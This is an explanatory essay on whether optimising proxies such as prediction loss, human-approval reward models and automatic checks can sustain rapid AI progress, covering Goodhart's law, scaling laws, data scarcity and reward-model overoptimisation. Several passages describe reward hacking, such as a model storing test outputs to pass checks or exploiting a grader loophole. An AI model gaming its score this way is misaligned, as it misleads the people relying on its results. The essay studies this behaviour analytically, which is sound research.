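# Whether optimising proxy metrics can drive rapid AI capability gains

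## What a proxy metric is, and the argument about fast progress

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of something they want but cannot easily measure. Schools optimise exam marks in place of learning, and hospitals optimise waiting times in place of quality of care. AI developers use proxies at every stage of building a system. They train language models to predict text, please human raters, get maths problems right, and write code that passes tests. People rarely want these things for their own sake. They want systems that do useful, correct work, much of which cannot be checked against a known answer. Researchers disagree about whether optimising proxies intensively can keep producing fast gains in what people want, or whether faulty measures, scarce data and rising costs will prevent that.

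### A sudoku and a diet

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses sudoku and diets to show that some solutions are much easier to check than others. A sudoku can take half an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute by reading along its rows, columns and boxes. A new diet, such as Wei's example of eating only bison and broccoli, takes seconds to propose but years to check.

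The *target* is whatever the person wants, such as a correct grid or good health over decades. A *verifier* is any procedure that scores an attempt, such as an answer key, a set of tests, a trained model or a human being. For the sudoku, the score and the target are practically the same, since a full grid that breaks no rule is a solved puzzle. The dieter cannot wait decades for a score, so she needs a *proxy*, a quantity she can measure now and optimise instead. Suppose she chooses to minimise the number of calories on the menu. She can add them up in seconds, and for someone who overeats, a lower total usually goes with better health. An *independent measure* is a check on the target that nobody optimised, such as a doctor's examination of the dieter three years later.

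A task is *easy to verify* when people can check its results quickly, cheaply and reliably. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, an essay for general readers, Helen Toner points out that this differs from having a definite answer. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory. A poem that must meet a list of constraints has no single right answer, but a reader can see at once whether it meets them. People can also make a task easier to verify by working on it beforehand. Wei's examples are the answer key to a maths competition and a good set of tests for a programming problem. Each takes effort to prepare, but people can then use it to score any number of attempts.

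### How training uses a score

A language model starts as a large network of adjustable numbers. In *pre-training*, developers adjust these numbers using an enormous body of text, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in the text. The proxy metric is prediction error. Most of the text is human writing, so this stage pushes the model towards reproducing what people write.

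*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. The model produces an output, a verifier scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over outputs, and they call the task, tools and verifier together an *environment*. The score can come from human preferences, usually through a second model that has learned to predict them, or from an automatic check such as an answer key. Training on automatic checks is called *RL with verifiable rewards*, which Andrej Karpathy described in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) as the major new training stage of that year. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that human preferences are noisy, while automatic checks are less noisy but seldom return a positive result on hard problems and usually capture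 "only a narrow notion of quality".

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy in ways that do not serve the target. Training encourages it because the algorithm strengthens whatever scored well, based on the score alone. Suppose a developer rewards programs that pass ten tests. A program that stores the ten expected outputs will pass them all but be useless for anything else. If one attempt in a thousand does this while the genuine attempts fail, training will make such attempts more common. Checking results automatically does not prevent this by itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that "verifiable is not the same as un-gameable". For example, a search system scored by its word overlap with a reference answer can earn credit for extracting the wrong passage. *Overoptimisation* is the broader term for optimising a proxy past the point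 at which the target stops improving or gets worse.

### The case for fast progress

The optimistic argument has four steps.

1. Developers can optimise whatever they can measure. Wei takes this to be the lesson of deep learning's history, in which "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized".
2. The measure need only correlate with the target. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay from an AI safety group about software engineering, describes metrics that a system could game, or that capture quality imperfectly, but on which doing better generally means doing better.
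3. Once scoring is automatic, developers can pour computing power into it. With human graders, Toner observes, a model gets only as many attempts as the company can pay people to mark. With automatic grading, compute becomes the main limit.
4. The gains carry over to tasks that nobody trained on (*transfer*), or they help developers to build better proxies for those tasks.

There is early evidence for both halves of the last step. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), RL on maths problems alone raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 26.5 to 64.2 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended chat. That test is also a proxy, because another model marks the answers. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) built a better proxy for tasks that are only partly checkable. They turned each prompt into a checklist, had a model mark each item, and trained on the result. Scores on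 a separate rule-based test of instruction following rose by up to 11.1 points. However, partial credit can also reward incomplete answers.

Toner thinks rapid progress will continue only if at least one of these two routes goes quite well. She guesses that developers will find ways to grade work automatically in a few more fields, which make up a small part of what people want from AI, and that training in those fields will generalise enough for small, hand-made datasets to cover the rest.

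Wei gives the best-known form of the argument, which he calls *verifier's law*. He claims that how easily developers can train AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task trainable. The sudoku has nearly all of them, but how many the diet has depends heavily on which score the dieter uses.

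| Property | Sudoku | Diet, scored by health decades later | Diet, scored by calories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Mostly, though people weigh long life against pleasure differently | Yes, about the count |
| Fast to verify: a few seconds each | Roughly; a computer needs far less | No, years | Yes |
| Scalable: many checks at once | Yes | Only in large, costly trials | Yes |
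| Low noise: the score tracks quality closely | Yes | Partly; genes, habits and luck blur it | No |
| Continuous reward: solutions are easy to rank | Not for one grid; an average over many puzzles gives a graded score | Yes | Yes |

The calorie count has every property the law requires except low noise. This is a general problem with the law, because a developer can get speed, scale, agreement and a graded score simply by choosing a convenient measure. The central question about proxies is whether the measure also tracks the quality of the solution, and the law assumes this as one of its conditions. The law therefore makes a strong prediction about tasks like sudoku and a much weaker one about tasks where only a proxy like the calorie count is available. Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI far better at verifiable work than at other work.

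His evidence has a related weakness. He notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) that researchers have proposed, but also that benchmarks without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. AI's track record therefore comes from tests that people chose for being easy to verify.

### When the correlation breaks

The oldest objection is that a correlation which holds while nobody relies on it may fail once people optimise for it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it in order to control something, and the idea now bears his name. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, all of which can befall the calorie counter:

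- Regressional: the menu with the lowest count owes part of its rank to counting errors, so it is less good than it looks.
- Extremal: eating less helps an overeater, but a menu close to zero calories starves her, because it lies outside the range where the correlation held.
- Causal: light eaters may be healthy because they also exercise, and cutting calories does not supply the exercise.
- Adversarial: a food company that knows shoppers go by the label prints a smaller serving size on it.

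How much damage to expect from optimising a proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. Write the proxy as M = G + e, where G is the target and e is an error independent of it. If both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero, then the expected target at a given proxy score is M × var(G) / (var(G) + var(e)). With equal variances, each extra point on the proxy brings half a point on the target on average. The score overstates the gain, but the expected target keeps rising with the proxy, however hard the proxy is optimised. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant regard as unavoidable for any inexact metric. By itself, it reduces the gains that the optimistic argument predicts but does not refute the argument.

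If the error has a heavy tail, enormous errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error's tail follows a power law and is thicker than the target's, proxy and target become negatively correlated among the top proxy scores, so selecting harder on the proxy makes the target worse. A loophole in a grader resembles such an error, since very few outputs hit it and those that do get full marks without earning them. Real errors may also depend on the target, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence to classify the effects by strength.

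The extremal form is harder to anticipate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to extrapolation, since typical outputs are safe but optimising too hard leads outside the typical range, where behaviour can change sharply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI example of the causal form. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers run long, a model trained to predict human ratings may reward length, and training will then produce longer answers that are no better. The paper excludes adversarial effects because models at the time were too weak to manipulate their graders, and it cautions that its results might not hold for stronger models.

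This objection applies to the optimistic argument's plan to optimise the proxy with large amounts of compute. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that Goodhart effects matter more as the proxy is optimised more strongly. The plan also assumes that a correlation observed under weak optimisation will hold under strong optimisation, and nobody can tell whether it will from the correlation alone.

### Scarce tasks and rising costs

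Even with a perfect metric, developers need data or tasks to apply it to. The stock of human text for pre-training is finite, and RL needs a supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current model, each with a way to score attempts. Where humans have to do the scoring, harder tasks require more specialised people, who are fewer, slower and more expensive. Developers could ask AI systems to build the environments, but Redwood Research notes that it is "not super easy" to verify whether an environment is reasonable. If so, producing good proxies is itself partly a hard-to-verify task, and proponents of the optimistic argument can't simply assume a supply of them.

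The supply of tasks that can be scored automatically may nonetheless be less fixed than it looks. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models released over three years on the same task, reproducing an experiment from a published AI safety paper, and counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. The earliest attempts were so far off that a checker could hardly have distinguished between them, and the task would have looked unsuitable for automatic scoring. Once models began to produce partial solutions, the same requirements separated better attempts from worse ones. This is only one task, and a code-heavy one, but it suggests that some tasks look uncheckable only because the models attempting them are still weak.

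The remaining objection is that training gets more expensive as problems get harder. RL learns little from a problem on which every attempt fails, and a model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once, which means 100 attempts if p is 1% and 10,000 if it is 0.01%. Harder problems also tend to need longer attempts and more expensive checks; testing an idea in machine learning may mean training another model. If a score rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, three such increases require a thousand times the original compute. Progress can then look fast while spending is growing fast, and slow down as soon as spending growth does. An optimist can reply that training raises p, so problems that were once too hard to learn from become useful. How far this offsets the rising cost is an empirical question.

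### Whether checking is easier than producing

Much of the optimism rests on an intuition that checking work is generally easier than producing it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed answer takes a split second. The alignment researcher Jan Leike extends the idea to messier work in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large body of code, but if a second model points to a suspected bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier.

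John Wentworth, in *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, thinks the intuition is misleading. He argues that close research into almost any object in his house would show it to be bad in ways he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a badly placed screen makes the neck sore hours later, and most people never trace the ache to the screen. Manufacturers have no reason to fix such flaws when buyers do not know to look for them. Another objection, from the discussion of his essay, is that factoring and similar puzzles belong to a class of problems that computer scientists define by easy checking, so they cannot show that checking is easy elsewhere. A shopper who wants the fridge that will serve her best in the long run cannot write down a test for it. For some tasks, checking is harder than doing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure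 can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop.

Critics replied that Wentworth was arguing against the claim that checking is *easy*, when the claim at issue was that checking is *easier than producing*. For example, sitting in a chair to test whether it is comfortable takes far less effort than building one, even if the sitter misses problems with her posture.

The reply seems right about delegating work to other people, but it does not go far enough for training on a proxy. RL needs a check that takes little time and effort in absolute terms, because it will run a vast number of times. The check must also cover the properties people care about, because training does not protect a property that the score leaves out. The sore neck therefore matters here even if checking chairs is easier than making them. Training can also change how hard it is to check the work. OpenAI's *Prover verifier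 games improve legibility* reported that when researchers optimised strong models solely for correct answers, the solutions could become harder to follow, and human evaluators with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in assessing them.

### Three claims about speed

People who say AI is improving fast may mean that proxy scores are rising fast, that the capabilities those scores are meant to measure are improving fast, or that progress is accelerating. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

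A chart of benchmark results can show that a proxy score is rising, but showing that the target is rising too requires an independent measure. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 argues that a benchmark measures the simplest way to raise the score on it, which repeatedly turns out to be something other than the ability it is named after.

Progress accelerates when the gain in each period is larger than the gain in the last, and the choice of scale can create or hide this effect. When the reproduction task with 14 requirements was graded pass or fail, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, and the ability seemed to arrive all at once. When the same outputs were scored by the number of requirements met, they showed steady improvement since GPT-3.5. A claim that progress will keep accelerating also needs a mechanism, such as AI systems speeding up the research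 that produces their successors, and a high score on any one task does not establish one.

Four questions keep these claims apart when put to a particular case of training:

1. Did the proxy rise?
2. Did an independent measure of the target rise with it?
3. What did the gain cost in compute, data and human work?
4. Where did it stop?

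## Predicting the next word: the proxy behind pre-training

Next-token prediction is the longest-running test of whether optimising a proxy can produce what people want. As developers reduced prediction error, models learned to translate, write code and answer questions, although nobody had set out to train them on each task. The usual explanation is that predicting text well often requires these abilities. A model that reliably predicts the word after "The French for cheese is" has learned some French, and one that predicts the last line of a worked sum has learned some arithmetic.

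### Scoring a guess

The standard measure of prediction error is *cross-entropy loss*. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.61 on that token. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 90% it is 0.11. Every token gets its own score, whereas RL often gives a single score for a whole attempt.

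The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. A loss of 2 is equivalent to always choosing between about seven equally likely tokens. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) explains that the difference between two models' losses is the extra information per token that the worse model needs to encode the text. This difference adds up over many tokens, so a model whose loss is 0.05 lower than another's gives a typical 100-token passage about 150 times the probability.

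### What more data buys

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that a simple formula described the final loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the penalty for a network of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. Researchers call this the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team built to test it.

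The team's original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected formula is:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Ten times as much data multiplies the last term by 10^−0.366, or 0.43, whatever the starting point, which is a 57% reduction. Developers can use this regularity to forecast the result of a larger run, but each tenfold increase reduces the term by a smaller absolute amount than the one before.

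| Training tokens | Data term | Fall in loss from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.458 | |
| 100 billion | 0.197 | 0.261 |
| 1 trillion | 0.085 | 0.112 |
| 10 trillion | 0.037 | 0.048 |

The last step lowers the loss less than a fifth as much as the first, but takes a hundred times as many additional tokens.

The compute required rises even faster. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of data to parameters hardly changes with the compute budget, because the two exponents are nearly equal. Besiroglu and colleagues put this ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. Using ten times the data therefore means using ten times the parameters and a hundred times the compute, which reduces the part of the loss that training can remove by a little more than half.

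Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments* that most of the cost of developing a model goes on experiments, not the final training run. Small trial runs can replace large ones, but only with careful tuning. The team could not see the scaling law when they tried 16 combinations of training settings at each model size, but with 256 they obtained an accurate one, using models as small as 4 million parameters.

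No amount of data or compute removes the constant E. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that would remain even for an ideal predictor. For example, a reader who knows English perfectly still has to guess the word after "My sister's name is". E depends on the text and on how developers split it into tokens, and researchers can only estimate it by extrapolation. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) estimates E at 1.35 for a different body of text, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 1.6.

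A model whose loss is close to this floor can still have much room to improve. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. An older model, Gopher, used about the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. Chinchilla still beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and its score of 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects, was more than seven points higher. This is probably partly because loss is an average over all tokens. Only a small minority of tokens depend on a piece of knowledge or a step of reasoning, so a model can get much better at predicting them while the average barely changes.

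### From loss to performance on tasks

Chinchilla is only one model. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested them on 12 sets of tasks, from reading comprehension to school maths. When they plotted scores against loss, models of all sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the position of such curves depends mainly on the pre-training data, while model size and even large differences in architecture have little effect.

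In both studies, researchers looked for a relation between loss and ability after the fact. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) came closer to an independent check in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They chose between training methods by loss alone and ran task benchmarks only after choosing. Their best method beat the best version of the standard one by over 9% on average on three tests of science and common sense.

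Other researchers have found exceptions to this pattern. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), larger models did better on tasks than smaller ones with the same loss, and models kept improving on tasks after their loss had levelled off. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps the network's numbers small. In three of five groups, some models with a lower loss did worse after further training for particular tasks, so a developer who chose the model with the lowest loss would not have chosen the best one.

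*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. It also showed that the choice of text for measuring the loss can reverse a comparison. On a question-answering test, models trained on one web collection scored higher than models trained on another at the same loss when the researchers measured that loss on web text, but lower when they measured it on computer code.

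The 39% includes only tasks whose scores follow a simple curve that researchers could extrapolate. On some of the other 28 tasks, scores still rise as loss falls, but noisily or in a sudden jump. On others, they stall or get worse.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. With the data held fixed, a lower loss usually brings greater ability, though there are exceptions and the shape of the improvement varies from task to task. In their 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues themselves assume that models with equal loss have equal abilities as long as the pre-training data stays the same, "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance". Across different data, loss is a poor guide to ability. Developers can therefore minimise loss on a given body of text, but they need to look at task performance to decide which text to use.

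### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps came from the scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their argument that all-or-nothing metrics produce apparent leaps, while continuous metrics show smooth and predictable change. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and only a perfect match earns credit. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, scores 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. A chart of the scores stays flat for a long time and then shoots up, even though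 the underlying skill has improved steadily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which a benchmark reports only whether a score has passed a threshold, so the reported result jumps from 0 to 1 even though the score grows smoothly with model size.

Scoring does not account for every jump, however. In experiments by Du and colleagues, models did no better than random guessing on MMLU and three other sets of exam and maths questions until their loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong marking on the two exam sets with a continuous measure, the probability the model gave the correct option. A second continuous measure improved before the threshold, though the researchers argue that this need not reflect progress on the task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes the claim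 that emergent abilities vanish under a better metric, citing discontinuities in modular arithmetic and some translation tasks.

A more recent explanation is consistent with both views. It holds that an individual network can gain a skill abruptly while the average over many networks rises smoothly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks that differed only in their random starting point. On some tasks the networks split into two clusters, one that could do the task and one that could not, with few in between. The split remained under a continuous metric, and larger networks were more likely to be in the successful cluster. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that in small models the jump comes when a network learns a particular attention pattern, which controls what information it draws from earlier tokens.

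The proxy can therefore fall slowly and predictably while something people want improves suddenly. Developers cannot tell from the loss curve alone when a particular skill will arrive.

### How much text is left

The data term keeps falling only while developers have more text to add. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated) estimated that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. It estimated that only 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, was good enough for training. Allowing for using that text several times, it put the effective stock at about 400 trillion tokens.

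The largest known training sets at the time had 10 to 15 trillion tokens. They had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, while the researchers expected the web to grow by no more than 10% a year. At 2.4-fold a year, a training set of 15 trillion tokens would reach 400 trillion in less than four years. The median forecast for using up the stock was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

Developers will run out of text sooner if they overtrain small models, meaning they train them on far more text than the Chinchilla formula advises. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says developers do this deliberately because small models are cheaper to run after training. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that overtraining by a factor of five would exhaust the supply of text about a year earlier. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that models keep learning in extremely long training runs, but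 more slowly than the scaling law predicts.

Finding more human text would not help for long. Using private messages and posts from closed social media platforms would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, and would violate users' privacy. Paying people to write is impractical at this scale. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing full-time for a year would produce about 70 trillion words, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

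### Getting more from the same text

The simplest remedy is to train a model on the same text more than once. The standard result comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Muennighoff and colleagues. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises it as showing that up to four passes over the data are nearly as good as fresh text, after which the benefit drops off quickly.

Qin and colleagues have since found that the value of repetition depends on the model. They replaced D in the scaling law with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and η is the value of each one relative to a fresh token. In their experiments, η fell as repetition increased, and fell faster for larger models. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their fitted values imply that three extra passes are worth about 2.1 passes of new text,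 and that endless repetition would be worth only about four. The effect on the loss is small at first. After four passes, the data term is only about 12% higher than it would be with the same amount of fresh text.

Extrapolating from models of at most 600 million parameters, they conclude that the advice to make four passes over the data holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained at about the Chinchilla ratio, and that larger models should repeat data less. They also expect paraphrased text to stop helping at around 7 billion parameters, but the model that wrote the paraphrases was small, so a better model might change this result.

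Villalobos and colleagues reviewed research on *synthetic data*, which is text that models write or rewrite, and found mixed results. Models trained repeatedly on their own output tended to produce more uniform and less realistic text, although mixing in human writing reduced the problem. Later results have been more encouraging. Qin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Maini and others, in which rephrasing web pages made training about three times faster, and a 2025 study by Kang and others, which reported speed-ups of five to ten times from a mixture with about 30% rephrased text. But reaching a given loss sooner does not mean a model can reach a lower one, and in Qin and colleagues' own experiments the benefit of paraphrasing levelled off as they added more.

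Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go if data were scarce and compute unlimited. They trained on only 200 million tokens of web text. Under the usual method, adding parameters or passes over the data eventually raised the loss on unseen text. They fixed this by raising weight decay to as much as 30 times the usual setting. Training several models separately and combining their predictions lowered the loss further. Five combined models did as well as the usual method would have done with 3.75 times the data, and the team estimated that the approach could at best match the usual method with 5.17 times the data.

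A single small model trained on the original text mixed with the output of eight combined models kept 83% of the benefit of combining them. More surprisingly, a model trained on real text mixed with the output of another model of the same size outperformed that other model. In further training on maths, eight combined models that had used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, against 39.2% for a standard model that had used 73 billion.

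It is unclear how much of this saving would hold at the scale of the largest models. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the largest training sets are thousands of times bigger. Their extrapolation suggests that the savings persist. Even if they do, needing a fifth as much data would postpone the limit by just under two years at the old growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, and developers would have to use more compute to gain that time. The shortage of text therefore looks more likely to make progress increasingly expensive than to stop it, but nobody has published evidence that the expense stays affordable at the frontier.

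### Why this score is hard to game

Pre-training gives a model few opportunities for reward hacking. The text exists before training starts, and the model's guesses do not change it. The model cannot choose easier documents or improve its score with an answer that merely looks good. It can lower its loss only by giving more probability to the tokens that come next.

Overconfidence also raises the average loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Suppose one word comes next in 70% of cases and a single alternative in the other 30%. A model that gives the first word a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61. The loss rises to 0.69 if the model gives that word 50%, and to 1.39 if it gives it 99%.

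The one remaining shortcut is to memorise the training text, which lowers the loss on that text without improving predictions elsewhere. Researchers can easily detect this by measuring the loss on held-back text, as Kim and colleagues did when too many passes over the training text made their models worse.

The proxy still differs from the target, because it favours whatever people tend to write. If most web pages repeat a popular mistake, a model that gives the correct statement a higher probability than the mistake will have a higher loss than a model that matches the pages. Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger network fixes this.

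Synthetic data also weakens the protection that fixed text provides. Once models write part of the training text, developers have to decide which outputs to keep, and a flawed check can let bad ones through. Villalobos and colleagues observed that synthetic data had shown the most promise in mathematics, programming and games, where outputs are relatively easy to check, and that its usefulness for ordinary language was less clear.

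## Human approval scores: reward models and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) lacks the protection that pre-training gets from fixed text, because the model itself writes the text that people judge. Training then reinforces whatever they approve of, whether or not it benefits them.

Approval is still a useful proxy. In 2022, training on a modest number of human choices between answers made language models much more useful. However, optimising too hard for approval eventually makes the answers worse, even as the approval score keeps rising.

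### From choices to a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned its pre-trained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers and worked in three steps:

1. Labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
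2. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers from the team's models. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise choices. The team trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict these choices.
3. The team ran RL on about 31,000 further prompts, with the reward model scoring every answer. This step needed no human labels.

The reward model gives each answer a number, r. The difference between two numbers determines how likely it considers a labeller to prefer answer A to answer B:

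P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted probability that the labeller chose A is 73% if A scores one point higher than B, and 88% if it scores two points higher. The loss is calculated as in pre-training, but from the probability given to the labeller's actual choice. With a one-point lead for A, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss.

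During RL, the team subtracted a penalty from the reward if the policy moved too far from its starting point. They measured the distance by *KL divergence*. To calculate it, one samples outputs from the new policy, divides each output's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. Identical policies have a KL divergence of zero. If the new policy makes each of its outputs ten times as likely as the old policy did, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3.

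Labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70%. The reward models therefore predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice would have.

### What the approval score bought

Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

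People gave these verdicts, not the reward model, but they were largely the same people whose choices had trained it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also asked labellers who had supplied no training data, and these labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

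The main 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model did slightly worse on a test of truthfulness than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size, although larger versions improved. RL also lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing pre-training text into the RL stage greatly reduced these drops.

The comparison most relevant to fast progress was between InstructGPT and GPT-3 models tuned on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks, many of them designed for automatic scoring. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Labellers could score this open-ended work by their approval, even though it had no answer key.

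Much of the gain probably came from making existing abilities easier to use. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could do these things too, but needed more careful prompting. Users still got a large improvement, and it took tens of thousands of prompts rather than another hundredfold increase in model size.

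### Optimising past the peak

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI studied what happens when developers keep optimising a proxy. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the *gold* model, and treated its scores as the truth.

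The gold model chose one answer from each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers kept 10% of these comparisons for testing. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict the gold model's choices. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and used the gold model to score the results. The gold score was an independent measure, which real developers rarely have in such quantity.

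They optimised using RL and *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n answers and the researchers keep the one the proxy scores highest. A riddle from the experiment, asking what is full of holes but still holds water, shows how this can go wrong. With ten samples, the top-scoring answer was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With a hundred samples, it was an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model.

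Results for single questions are erratic. With 30,000 samples the proxy picked an answer about a pothole, and the gold model scored it slightly above the sponge, a reminder that the gold model is itself only a stand-in for human judgement. When the researchers averaged over many questions, however, the gold score followed a smooth curve that rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves were:

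- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the improvement in the gold score. For best-of-n, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly it fades. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.1, and suppose the proxy score rises by one point for each unit of d. (In the experiment, the proxy scores also rose roughly in a straight line.)

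| d | KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

At d = 10 the answers are no better than before optimisation began, though the proxy score is twice what it was at d = 5, where the answers were best. A developer who could see only the proxy score would have no reason to stop at d = 5.

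These coefficients are chosen for easy arithmetic. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion samples per question. The researchers used at most 60,000, which gives a d of about 3.2. If a worse proxy had a β of 0.25, the gold score would peak at d = 2, or about 150 samples, and would improve by 1 point instead of 2.5.

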